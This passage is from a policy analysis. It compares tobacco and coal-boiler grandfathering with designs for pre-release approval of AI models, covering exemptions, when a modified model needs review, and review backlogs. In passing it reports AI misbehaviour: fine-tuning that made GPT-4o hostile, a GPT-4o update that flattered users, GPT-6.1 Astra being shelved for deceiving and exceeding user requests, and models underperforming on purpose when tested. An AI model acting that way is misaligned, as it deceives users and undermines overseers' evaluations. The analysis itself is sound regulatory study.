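Some would have lasted that long anyway. To isolate the exemption's effect, the researchers compared exempt boilers with regulated ones, controlling for size, location and state pollution rules. The final version of the study, *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025), found that the exemption lowered a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60 percent, which implies a fall from roughly 4 percent to 1.6 percent. It also kept each boiler running for about 1,150 more hours a year, or about 48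 full days.

The study estimates that the extra sulfur dioxide causes up to $2.5 billion in damage a year. The 2022 draft's estimate was up to $65 billion, so the damage estimate is much less certain than the effect on retirement. *Vintage differentiated regulations and plant survival* covers coal plants in 31 countries from 1962 to 2012. Bialek and colleagues report that it also links a wider gap between the rules for old and new plants to later retirement.

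The old plants were also much dirtier. Units that started operating in or before 1978 produced 45 percent of the electricity from fossil fuels in 2010 but 75 percent of the sulfur dioxide, according to GAO's *Air Emissions and Electricity Generation at U.S. Power Plants*.

Owners had good reason to keep their old coal plants running. The consultancy Synapse's *Grandfathering and Environmental Comparability* (1998) estimated that existing coal plants avoided about $9 billion a year in pollution control costs that new plants had to pay. It also predicted that few would close if they had to meet the standards for new plants. If that was right, many owners could have afforded to comply, and Congress could have given them a deadline instead of an exemption.

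The exemption may also have discouraged owners from improving old plants. *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* found some evidence that they invested less when modifying a plant could end its exemption.

Tobacco therefore looks fairly typical. In all three industries, old products kept an advantage for many years, and companies used old cigarettes and devices to bring in new ones. But only the boilers provide a good measurement of whether exempt products stayed in use longer. Cigarette sales were already falling long before 2009, so they can't show whether the exemption kept any brand on the market.

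### Hosted models retire quickly

Most hosted models, which run on their developer's own servers, do not stay in use for long. The table gives two dates for each of ten well-known models. The first comes from the version name and is usually within a few weeks of release. The second is the day the model leaves Anthropic's own platform or OpenAI's service for software developers.

| Model | Version date | Retirement date | Days between |
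|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | 29 February 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 676 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 6 August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 891 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 14 January 2027 | 640 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 604 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 14 May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 397 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 365 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 491 |
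| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 427 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 November 2025 | 22 January 2027 | 447 |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 1 April 2027 | 504 |

If a review took 507 days, the FDA's average for tobacco, six of these ten models would have been retired before the regulator reached a decision.

An exempt group of hosted models should therefore shrink by itself, which the exempt cigarettes and boilers did not. But lawmakers in 1977 also expected old boilers to disappear, and the exemption gave owners a reason to keep them. The dates in the table come from a market in which developers can replace an old model without approval. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the company retires models because keeping them available is costly and complicated, and it also needs the computing capacity for new releases.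 If reviews delayed those releases, the company would need the capacity less urgently and would have more reason to keep an exempt model available.

Retiring a model also may not end its use permanently. Google and Amazon set their own retirement dates for some of the Claude models they host. OpenAI may let some customers pay for dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date, and Anthropic keeps its old models and hopes to make them public again. A law that exempted a model for as long as it stayed in use would have to define when that use ended and whether a retired model could come back.

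### Newer models may be the more dangerous ones

The exemption spared cigarettes, which were among the most harmful tobacco products, while less harmful e-cigarettes needed review. Older AI models, by contrast, are probably less dangerous than newer ones, because a more capable model can do more damage. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, it called the model too dangerous to release publicly, according to Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*. It had sold earlier models to anyone. Exempting those earlier models would leave less danger on the market than Congress did when it exempted cigarettes in 2009.

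This is only a tendency. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe their newer models as safer and more capable, and an old model with weak safeguards could be easier to misuse than a more capable one with good safeguards.

The cutoff date matters because the most capable exempt models would be those released just before it. Each month later that lawmakers set the cutoff would exempt more of the models they have most reason to review. A date in the past therefore has a second advantage for AI, besides removing the reward for rushing a release. However, models released between the cutoff and the start of the law would need some temporary permission to stay in use.

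### Nobody can recall a downloaded model

The shutdown of June 2026 showed that a company can switch off a hosted model worldwide almost at once and switch it back on later. But anyone can copy the weights of a downloadable model, which are the numbers that determine how it behaves. The analyst firm Futurum points out in *The US Just Switched Off Anthropic’s Frontier Model* that no single party can revoke access once such a model is in circulation. Futurum presents this as an advantage for customers who worry about losing access, but it also means that a regulator's refusal would come too late to withdraw the model.

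A regulator could still tell the developer to stop offering the files and forbid cloud companies to run the model for customers. These steps would make the model harder to find and use, but someone with a copy and enough computing power could ignore them. Exempting a downloadable model therefore gives up less control than exempting a hosted one. The rush to release before the start date is also more serious for downloadable models, because a bad release in the last week would be permanent.

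### Five ways to treat released models

Suppose an approval law takes effect on 1 July 2028, and every model released from that day needs approval first. Three invented models are equally good at breaking into hospital networks, though their developers do not know it:

- Heron, a hosted model, comes out on 1 June, a month before the law begins.
- Kestrel, also hosted, is ready on 1 August, and its developer applies for approval that day.
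- Plover comes out on 1 June as files that anyone can download.

A six-month review reveals the problem. The regulator then approves a hosted model as soon as its developer adds a safeguard that blocks such attacks. The regulator refuses to approve Plover, because users could remove the safeguard from their copies. If the regulator did not intervene, Heron's developer would retire it on 1 September 2029, after 15 months.

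Under all five designs, Kestrel comes out with the safeguard, on 1 February 2029 at the earliest. The table shows the results for the other two.

| Design | Heron | Plover |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent exemption | Stays in use without the safeguard for 14 months after the law begins, or longer if its developer delays retirement | Remains available to download |
| Exemption with reporting duties | The same, unless a report reveals the problem and the regulator can act on it | Remains available; the developer can report its own tests but cannot see what people do with their copies |
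| Dated transition: apply by 1 October 2028, stop by 1 April 2029 without approval | Gets the safeguard or leaves the market after 9 months | Downloads from the developer stop by 1 April 2029; copies remain |
| Review on demand: the regulator tests old models in July and calls in the dangerous ones on 1 August | Gets the safeguard after 7 months, or goes offline after one month if the regulator suspends it | Downloads from the developer stop by 1 February 2029, or in August after a suspension; copies remain |
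| Review of everything on day one | Goes offline on 1 July 2028 and returns with the safeguard on 1 January 2029 at the earliest | Downloads from the developer stop on 1 July 2028; copies remain |

A permanent exemption treats Heron and Kestrel very differently, although they are equally dangerous. Kestrel's developer loses six months of sales while Heron's developer has the market to itself. If the regulator refused Kestrel, Heron could stay on the market with the same dangerous ability, just as exempt cigarettes stayed on sale when the FDA turned down new ones.

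Reporting duties would improve on this with little added burden. Anthropic, for example, proposes risk reports every six months, and its plan would also give developers 15 days to tell the government about a serious incident. Old models might still get little attention, because the reports would only have to give a representative picture across a developer's models, and the independent evaluator would be guaranteed access only to the most capable ones. Reports also achieve little unless the agency can act on them, and Anthropic's plan would let it restrict old models only in extreme cases.

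The opposite option, requiring review from day one, would leave no unreviewed hosted models in lawful use, but it would repeat the June 2026 shutdown across the whole industry. Heron would be one of about 90 models in the queue and could wait for years if the regulator reviewed ten at a time. Kestrel might have to wait behind old models that were about to be retired. The regulator would face pressure to let every model stay available in the meantime, as the FDA did with e-cigarettes in 2016.

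A transition with a fixed deadline suits hosted models better than it suited e-cigarettes. An e-cigarette maker could hope to sell its product for years, so it had a strong reason to apply. Approval would give Heron's developer only five more months of sales, from April to September 2029. The developer may retire the model early instead, which would leave the regulator with one fewer application to review.

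The transition needs a final date as well as a filing deadline. The FDA's 2017 deferral set no final date, while Congress allowed a total of only 90 days for synthetic nicotine. For AI, a total of nine months would be tight but not unreasonable. A single short extension could protect a developer that had applied properly and was waiting only because the regulator was late.

Review on demand makes the best use of scarce experts, because they can ignore old models that pose little risk. But the device record shows that an agency free to decide when to call in old products can put this off for 43 years, especially if it has to write a new rule each time. Review would therefore have to be triggered automatically when a model crosses a threshold. For example, the law could require developers to run a standard set of tests on every released model by a fixed date, and require a full review of any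 model that scored above a published level. The threshold would still miss dangers that have no accepted test, such as loss of control.

For hosted models, the best choice is probably a temporary exemption with a fixed end date, plus a power for the regulator to require review of the most dangerous models sooner. Users would have time to switch, the regulator could concentrate on a few models, and Heron would not keep its advantage over Kestrel for long. A permanent exemption would do less harm than it did for cigarettes if developers kept retiring models as fast as they do now. Lawmakers could not be sure of that, because the exemption might lead developers to keep exempt models in service longer.

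None of the five designs does much about Plover. Releasing it two months later would have mattered more than any of them, because the law would have applied before anyone had a copy. Lawmakers could close part of this gap by requiring developers to notify the regulator and wait a few weeks before publishing the weights of a highly capable model. This duty would start on the day the law passes, long before the full system is ready. The regulator would also need an emergency power to stop the release. The SAFE AI Act would make that power available almost immediately.

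## When should a changed AI model need a new review?

A developer can change an AI model many times after release. Suppose a regulator approves Heron, the invented hosted model, with its safeguard against attacks on hospital networks, and the developer then retrains it for six months. If the result still counts as Heron, the approval covers a model that nobody has reviewed. If every small change counts as a new model, the developer cannot fix a fault without applying again. An exemption raises the same problem, because an exempt model could become far more capable under its old name.

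Congress chose the strict answer for tobacco.

### Any modification makes a tobacco product new

The rule can require a cigarette maker to get a new FDA order because of a change it didn't request. In an example from the FDA's *Demonstrating the Substantial Equivalence of a New Tobacco Product* (2023), the filter supplier makes a change involving the antimicrobial agent in filter paper.

Cigarette makers can make some routine manufacturing changes without applying to the FDA. They can buy an identical ingredient from another supplier or improve their quality control. They can also adjust their mix of tobacco leaf after a bad growing season, because the FDA does not intend to enforce the application requirement in that case. But they must apply before adjusting the mix to make the smoke smoother or to change the nicotine level.

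Any change triggers a review, but some reviews are much lighter than others. The FDA expects certain changes, such as a switch to fire-safe paper or a change in ventilation of up to 11 percent, to leave a cigarette with the "same characteristics" as the old one, which simplifies the equivalence report. A company that changes only the number of cigarettes in a pack can file an even shorter report, and the FDA promises a decision after at most two rounds of review. An AI law could likewise require developers to tell the regulator about a broad range of changes but require a full review for only a few of them.

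For several years, starting with draft guidance in 2011, the FDA also treated the label as part of the product. In 2015 it narrowed this position so that a new label created a new product if it made the product distinct from the old one. Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds and other tobacco companies sued. The FDA's best argument rested on the statute's wording on equivalence. Congress had provided for new products with the same characteristics as an old one, and it defined characteristics as physical features. A product could therefore be new but physically the same only if something else, such as its label, had changed.

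The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected this argument on 16 August 2016 in *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States Food and Drug Administration*. "Label" and related words appear more than 150 times in the Act but not in its definition of a new product, so the court concluded that Congress had left labels out on purpose. But it upheld the FDA's position on quantity, so a pack of 24 cigarettes is a new product even if the company already sells the same cigarettes in packs of 20. Several of the companies said they had postponed label changes because of the guidance. They said this in their own lawsuit, but it is still more direct evidence of a freeze than most of what manufacturers have offered about product design.

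Health researchers at UCSF (2016) objected that a company could now sell unchanged Marlboros in teddy bear packs, and that children and parents might think these cigarettes were milder. The FDA keeps other powers over labels, including approval of any claim that a product is less harmful. But the researchers were right that a product's effects can change while its contents stay the same. An AI developer could likewise take a model it sold to programmers and offer it, unchanged, as a therapist.

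A supplement for a change to an authorised product covers only that change and refers back to the original application for the rest. According to the regulation in the eCFR, a company official must certify that nothing else about the product has changed, and risks prosecution for a knowingly false statement. The FDA gave examples for e-cigarettes when it published the rule in the Federal Register (2021). Changes that might increase harm or appeal strongly to young people do not suit a supplement. Minor changes to air flow probably do, as do software changes that affect only the user interface, so even a redesigned on-screen menu needs some form of application.

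An AI developer would struggle to sign that certificate. A manufacturer can replace a battery without changing the rest of the device, but further training adjusts parameters throughout a model and can affect behaviour the developer didn't mean to change.

### How a released model changes

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers about 20 percent of the time to selected questions unrelated to code. The further training changed how the model was inclined to behave without teaching it a dangerous skill.

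A small amount of training can also improve a model's abilities. For *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues trained an openly available model on 1,000 worked solutions written by a stronger one. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips and raised the model's score on a competition mathematics test from 27 to 50 percent. Someone could try the same method with worked examples of a dangerous skill such as hacking.

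The same experiment also tested longer reasoning. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a developer can let them do this for longer without retraining them. When the researchers did so, their model's score rose from 50 to 57 percent. The test had only 30 questions, so the gain was two correct answers, which is weak evidence on its own.

Giving a model new tools can matter more than either. A model that can run programs can scan a network rather than only describe how to do it. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had connected its Claude model to ordinary security-testing software and used it against about 30 organisations, succeeding in a few cases. The company did not measure what the model could have done without the tools. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which developers can sign to show that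 they comply with the EU's AI Act, lists access to tools and to more computing power as separate sources of risk.

System instructions, the text a developer places ahead of every conversation, add little to what a model can do but may change what it will do. Developers can change them within hours. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively. The company first changed the system instructions, then went back to the earlier version of the model. Under a rule as strict as the one for tobacco, it would have needed permission to change the instructions.

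OpenAI's new instructions were a kind of safety patch. Most patches make a model refuse more requests or add a filter that blocks certain answers, so they limit what users can get from the model without removing its ability. A patch that involves training can have side effects, as any training can, and a patch that blocks too much can stop hospital staff from testing their own defences.

Other people modify models as well, and those who change a downloaded copy need not tell the developer.

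### Five tests for when a review is due

Lawmakers could require a new review after any change. This rule would be easy to understand and hard to evade, and it would cover every dangerous update. But it would also cover trivial changes, such as correcting a spelling mistake in the system instructions. A developer that updated its model weekly would have to file 52 applications a year, nearly all of them unnecessary.

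A second approach is to measure how much computing power the change used. According to Freshfields, a law firm, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one if the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to create the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for the most powerful class of models and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. The Commission uses computing power as a proxy for what PYMNTS quotes as a "significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk".

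Counting computing power is easy, but it is a poor way to detect small, effective changes. The 16 chips in the mathematics experiment could have performed at most about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ operations in 26 minutes. That is less than a thousandth of the lower substitute threshold, yet the model's score nearly doubled. Adding tools or changing system instructions requires no training, so the test misses those changes entirely.

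The EU threshold also does not apply to the original developer. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), another law firm's summary, further training by that developer never creates a new model. This does little harm under EU law, because the developer's duties continue throughout the model's life. In an approval law, the same rule would be a serious gap, because the developer could retrain an approved model as much as it liked without applying again.

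Under California's SB 53, the duty to report on a changed model depends on whether it has been "substantially modified", not on a numerical threshold. The law does not define the phrase, but it requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to report. That is reasonable when the only consequence is a report. If a substantial modification meant months off the market, developers would have a strong reason to define the phrase narrowly, so the regulator would have to define it instead.

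Testing for capability comes closest to the actual concern. The developer or an independent evaluator runs the same dangerous-capability tests on the old and new versions, and a large enough rise triggers a full review. The tests have to cover the system as people will use it, with its tools connected and its longest permitted reasoning. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that an August 2026 FDA discussion paper likewise suggests evaluating medical devices that use generative AI in their final form, as configured for use, and "not the foundation model standing alone".

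If a model answers about half the questions correctly, such tests need around 800 questions to clearly distinguish a five-point difference between two versions from chance, assuming separate runs. A model may also deliberately perform worse when it detects a test, a behaviour the EU code classes as deception. There is still no accepted test for loss of control.

Finally, the regulator can approve changes before they happen. Since 2022 US law has let the FDA do this for medical devices, and makers of AI software use the option. Suppose a company wants to sell a program that looks for tumours in scans. With its application it files a plan that describes the changes it expects to make (such as retraining on images from more hospitals), how it will test each one, and what risks each could bring. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again, as long as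 each one passes the tests in the plan. Any other significant change still needs a new submission.

This works well for changes a company can foresee. In its August 2026 paper, the FDA asked the industry what should happen when a developer cannot fully specify future modifications to a generative AI device, according to DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). Frontier developers would have the same difficulty, because they often discover what a model has learned only after training it.

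### Three updates to Heron

Suppose Heron's developer prepares three updates:

- A safety patch blocks a newly discovered trick that gets around the hospital safeguard.
- A new tool lets Heron run programs on a remote computer, which makes it much better at hacking.
- A further training run, with 40 percent as much computing power as the original, improves Heron at most tasks, including hacking.

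Ideally the patch would reach users the same day, and the other two updates would wait for a review.

| Test | Safety patch | New tool | Large training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any change | Waits for review, while the trick keeps working | Review | Review |
| A third of original computing power, for everyone | No review | No review | Review |
| The same threshold, for outside modifiers only, as in the EU | No review | No review | Review only if another company does the training |
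| "Substantially modified" | Probably no review | Depends on the definition | Almost certainly review |
| Measured change in capability | Short tests, then release | Review, if the tests include the tool | Review, if the rise passes the threshold |
| Plan approved in advance | Released at once, if it passes the plan's tests | Review, unless the plan covers such tools | Review |

The strict test does the most harm in the case in the first column, because the delay leaves users exposed to a danger that the developer already knows how to remove. The computing threshold gives the wrong result for the tool. It would also require review of a harmless update if the developer had spent the same 40 percent on teaching Heron to translate rare languages.

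No single test handles all three updates well, but two of them each catch what the other misses. A plan approved in advance could let the developer release safety patches immediately if it runs a short set of tests, reports each patch and can undo it. Whether other updates need a full review would depend on capability tests of the whole system. A very large training run may create dangers that those tests do not cover, so exceeding a computing threshold could also trigger a review, even for the original developer. This would occasionally mean reviewing a harmless run, which is acceptable because runs of that size are rare and expensive.

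When someone other than the original developer modifies a model, the regulator would have to decide who must apply for the new review. The EU limits an outside modifier's duties to the modification, which is fair to a small company that cannot examine the original model. But the danger may come from the combination, as when one company's model is connected to another's hacking tools. The company that offers the combined product to users is in the best position to test it, with help from the original developer.

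### Could a new model qualify by comparison with an approved one?

A route like substantial equivalence would save an AI regulator a lot of work, because many new models are cheaper or faster versions of existing ones. The comparison would also be easier than for tobacco. A cigarette from 2007 goes stale, but a regulator can keep an exact copy of an approved AI model and, years later, run it through the same tests as a new one.

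The EU's code already has a version of this idea. A developer can skip the usual outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have completed the code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the code was published in July 2025. The developer must also know the reference model well, so it will usually choose one of its own, as tobacco companies do with their predicates.

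Accepting every model from before July 2025 as a reference resembles accepting every cigarette from 2007, since a reference model that old need not have passed the assessment. The rule is easier to defend for AI, because a new model probably adds little danger if it is no more capable than one that millions of people have already used. The argument weakens when the two models behave differently. Betley and colleagues' retrained GPT-4o might have matched the original on a test of hacking skill, but it was clearly less safe.

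An approval law could sensibly let a new model qualify by comparison with a reference model only if the reference model has itself passed a full review and the new model adds no tools or uses. Under that rule, Heron with a remote computer could not qualify by comparison with Heron without one, even though the underlying model is the same.

### How small steps add up

Suppose the law requires a full review when an update raises a model's score on a hacking test by more than 5 points over the previous version. A developer releases ten updates that each raise the score by 4 points. None triggers a review, and the model ends up scoring 40 points higher than the version the regulator approved. The developer may not be trying to evade review, because frequent small updates are a normal way to improve software.

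Surgical meshes drifted in this way over about seven generations of comparison. Tobacco law partly guards against such drift, because a company that picks a recent predicate must still show equivalence to a product from 2007. Medical device law has a partial safeguard for devices with change plans. A company that cites one as its predicate must use the version the FDA originally cleared, before any changes made under the plan.

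The equivalent for AI is to compare every update with the last version that passed a full review. In the example, the second update would bring the total to 8 points and trigger a review. Reviewers would then have to judge whether the model is safe enough, not just whether it is close to the old one. Otherwise they would approve another small rise each time and set a higher starting point for the next review.

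A fixed comparison catches drift only in what the tests measure. Lawmakers could therefore also require a full review at set intervals, regardless of test scores. Most hosted models would get one or two annual reviews, since they have recently left service between one and two and a half years after release.

A product can also change when its maker changes nothing. A hospital's diagnostic program may rely on another company's general-purpose model and behave differently after that company updates the model, just as a cigarette changes when the filter supplier treats the paper. The diagnostic program's maker cannot report a change it doesn't know about. An approval law would need to make model developers announce updates to the businesses that build on their models, and keep the old version available long enough for those businesses to test the new one.

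## How would the burden of review change what AI developers do?

AI developers would have many of the same reasons as e-cigarette makers to avoid review or to release products before it took effect. But AI products are different enough from e-cigarettes that some of the tobacco companies' responses would make little sense for AI developers. The table lists predictions of what developers would do if Congress required approval before release.

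| Tobacco response | Would it happen with AI? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Launching before the rules start | Likely, if the cutoff date is in the future | Developers can bring a launch forward by weeks and gain months without new rivals |
| Filing applications in bulk | Unlikely | A few companies make the leading models, and near-copies have little value |
| Putting off fixes | Unknown | A strict rule would discourage fixes, but developers could also make them in secret |
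| Staying just outside the definition | Likely | Developers decide how they train a model and who may use it |
| Leaving the market | Unlikely in the United States; temporary absences likely in smaller markets | The leading developers are American, but they can launch late elsewhere |
| Supply from abroad | Likely | Anyone can download foreign models whose developers publish the files |

### Early releases, bulk filing and late fixes

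OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna later that month. Gangwar (2026) calls this pace "breakneck speed" in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. A company working this fast could easily move a launch from July to June to beat a cutoff.

In 2025, two developers passed up a chance to release models before a regulatory cutoff. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 three days after the EU AI Act's 2 August cutoff for general-purpose models, and OpenAI released GPT-5 two days after that. Launching a week earlier would have gained them little, because the Act only gives older models more time to comply and does not require permission for a release. Under a law that required approval, an earlier launch could gain a developer months of sales.

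The Texas company that applied for 4.5 million e-liquids could reuse the same text for each flavour and nicotine strength. An AI developer has far fewer variants worth selling, but it would have more worth submitting if every update counted as a new model and could stay in use while its application was pending. Developers could then have their own models write the applications, which the regulator's staff would have to read.

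The effect of review on fixes is harder to predict. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company has a round-the-clock programme to deal with newly found ways around Astra's safeguards. If every repair needed approval, the developer might leave the gap open while it waited, or make the repair without telling the regulator. Hiding a repair would be easier than hiding a change to an e-cigarette's battery, because outsiders cannot see what changes on the developer's servers.

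### Staying outside the definition

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations such as Amazon, Apple and Nvidia access to Claude Mythos instead of releasing it to the public, according to CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026).

Anthropic limited access to Mythos for safety, but this also left European regulators unsure of their powers. Developers that have signed the EU's code must finish a full risk assessment two weeks before they place a model on the EU market. It was unclear whether the EU had any authority over a model with such limited access, according to *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an analysis by the law firm CMS. Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that European Commission officials were due in San Francisco in late May to ask for access. A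 Commission spokesperson had said that the EU would get access, if needed, once its enforcement powers began in August (IAPP).

A company that wanted to avoid review could copy this arrangement. It could sell a model to a few hundred large customers under private contracts and claim that the model had never been released. Lawmakers could close this gap by counting any use outside the company as a release, but that would also slow programmes that give defenders early access to a dangerous model. OpenAI, for example, first offered Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

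If the law applied only above a certain amount of computing power, a developer could train a model just below that threshold. OpenAI does not rely on such thresholds when it judges danger under its own safety rules, the Preparedness Framework. It uses the law's thresholds in a separate document for legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

### Would developers leave the market?

The best evidence on whether regulation keeps AI products out of a market comes from Europe. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by researchers at the AI policy institute GovAI, covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of these releases in the EU and 7 percent in the UK, relative to the United States. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, especially data protection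 law.

Few of these delays kept Europeans from the best model at the time. British users never had to wait for the top-ranked model. EU users waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it held that rank, but software developers there had access from the start. Companies also adapted, and in the first five months of 2026 they did not delay or withhold any publicly released model. Europe did not have access to Mythos, but it had GPT-5.5, which performed similarly in hacking tests, according to TechRepublic's *Locked Out of Claude Mythos, EU Turns to ChatGPT 5.5*.

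Delays have since returned for agents, products that use a model to carry out tasks. In September, Google blocked its Gemini Spark agent in the EU, Switzerland and the UK without giving a reason, according to *Google adds three features to its AI plans, and keeps a fourth* (Constantin, 2026). Meta's Muse agent reached the EU about three months after its US launch (Giret, 2026, *Meta's New Muse AI Agent is Now Available in the EU*).

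GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, but regulators could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026, after the study ended. None of these European rules requires approval of a model before release, so an approval law could cause longer delays. John Lidiard, one of the researchers, told Euronews (2026) that policymakers should consider delayed access when they design AI rules.

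A small country that required approval on its own should therefore expect to get some products late. The United States is in a stronger position because the leading developers have their staff and many of their customers there. Smaller American developers might give up on frontier models, as some small vape companies presumably did with e-liquids. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay against approval, argues that large firms can pay for lawyers and withstand delays, while start-ups and university laboratories cannot.

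### Unreviewed models from abroad

Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot also develop frontier models, and some publish theirs as open weights, which anyone can download. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Daniel Castro argues that these models would remain available online while American companies waited for permission.

How much this matters depends on how long a review takes. The best Chinese open-weight models are some months behind the best American ones. If a review takes one month, an approved American model will probably still be better than anything customers can download. If it takes a year, an unreviewed Chinese model may be the best available, and customers will have a reason to switch, as vapers did when only unauthorised products came in fruit flavours.

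Forbidding American cloud companies to host unreviewed models would limit how widely those models are used, because running a large model for many users takes expensive chips. A bank would also risk more by using an unreviewed model than a corner shop risks by selling an unauthorized vape such as a Geek Bar.

These measures would do little to stop a determined hacker, which is Castro's strongest point. Even so, holding back the most capable models for a while can be useful. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which people who protect computer systems may have an advantage. A few months' delay would give them time to repair flaws before attackers had equally good tools.

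### Delays that OpenAI chose for itself

OpenAI has recently held back two models without any law requiring it to. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework (OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026)). It paused some internal work on the model and voluntarily told the White House about the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September it concluded that Astra was at the Critical level but that its safeguards were strong enough. OpenAI released the model two days later (OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026)), 27 days after the first announcement.

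The successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October, but OpenAI shelved it in September because it showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked it to do (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The news came a day before AI executives were to meet President Trump (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*), so the company had some political reason to look careful. But it also gave up a product it had planned to sell within weeks. In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had tightened its requirements for training, testing and release since July, and that it would stop training or drop a release if the evidence of safety fell short.

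For such models, an approval law might add little delay if the regulator tested them while the developer was still working on the safeguards. The law would matter more when a company wanted to release a model that an outside reviewer would block. OpenAI sets its own standard and can lower it. In April 2025 it wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). Developers also disagree about when to slow down. In August, while OpenAI was holding Astra back, Anthropic said its most capable models did not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). A rule that applied to every developer would protect cautious companies from losing customers to less cautious ones.

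### How fast would a backlog grow?

If applications arrive faster than the regulator decides them, the backlog grows. How fast it grows depends on the number of new models, the length of each review and the number of review teams.

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026, GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. That is at least five models in 132 days, or about 14 a year, and five developers at that pace would release about 70 a year. Counting only the two main models, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, gives about 28 a year for five developers. GovAI's count of 375 releases over eight years averages 47 a year for four companies. A reasonable middle estimate is 48 a year, or four a month.

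Suppose the regulator has ten teams that each review one model at a time. If a review takes six months, together they decide 10 ÷ 6, or about 1.7, applications a month. If four applications arrive each month, the backlog grows by about 2.3 a month, or 28 a year.

Including updates changes the result far more than any plausible error in the number of new models would. If each of the five developers also files one update a week, about 22 more applications arrive each month.

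| Time per review | Decisions a month | Monthly growth of backlog, new models only | Monthly growth of backlog, with weekly updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10 | None | 16 |
| 3 months | 3.3 | 0.7 | 22.7 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 2.3 | 24.3 |
| 17 months (the FDA's average for tobacco) | 0.6 | 3.4 | 25.4 |

There is some precedent for a one-month review. In June the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, then cleared a broad launch 12 days later, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Astra's 27 days were also under a month. But neither case was a full review by an outside regulator, and companies and officials both had strong reasons to finish quickly.

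With six-month reviews and no updates, a developer that applied after the first year would have 28 applications ahead of it. At 1.7 decisions a month, it would wait almost 17 months for a free review team, then another six for the review itself. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* puts the useful life of a model at 10 to 15 months, so many models would be out of date before their review began.

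If a team takes six months to review a new model, the regulator would need 24 teams to keep up with four new models a month. If updates got the same review, it would need about 154 teams. But if a team could check an update in a week, five more teams could handle the updates, for a total of 29.

New products built on an old model could also add to the queue. When OpenAI introduced its Dots agents in September, it described them in an appendix to Astra's existing safety report, because they run on Astra (OpenAI 2026). Under a rule as strict as tobacco's, the agents would have needed their own application.

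If the wait grew to two years, developers would file fewer applications by combining several improvements into one release or dropping their less profitable models. The backlog would then be smaller than the table suggests, but customers would lose products that nobody had found dangerous.

### Using a model without releasing it

A cigarette earns its maker nothing until someone buys it, but an AI model can be valuable to its developer before release because staff can use it to write software and do research. OpenAI has a stage of internal use before release, in which employees use its models for real work and the models can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's safeguards.

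Requiring approval before release would probably lengthen the period when developers use a new model only internally. A developer that had to wait six months would lose sales but could keep using the model itself. It might decide that its best model was worth more as a private research tool and never apply for approval. The public and the regulator would then know less about the most capable systems than they do now.

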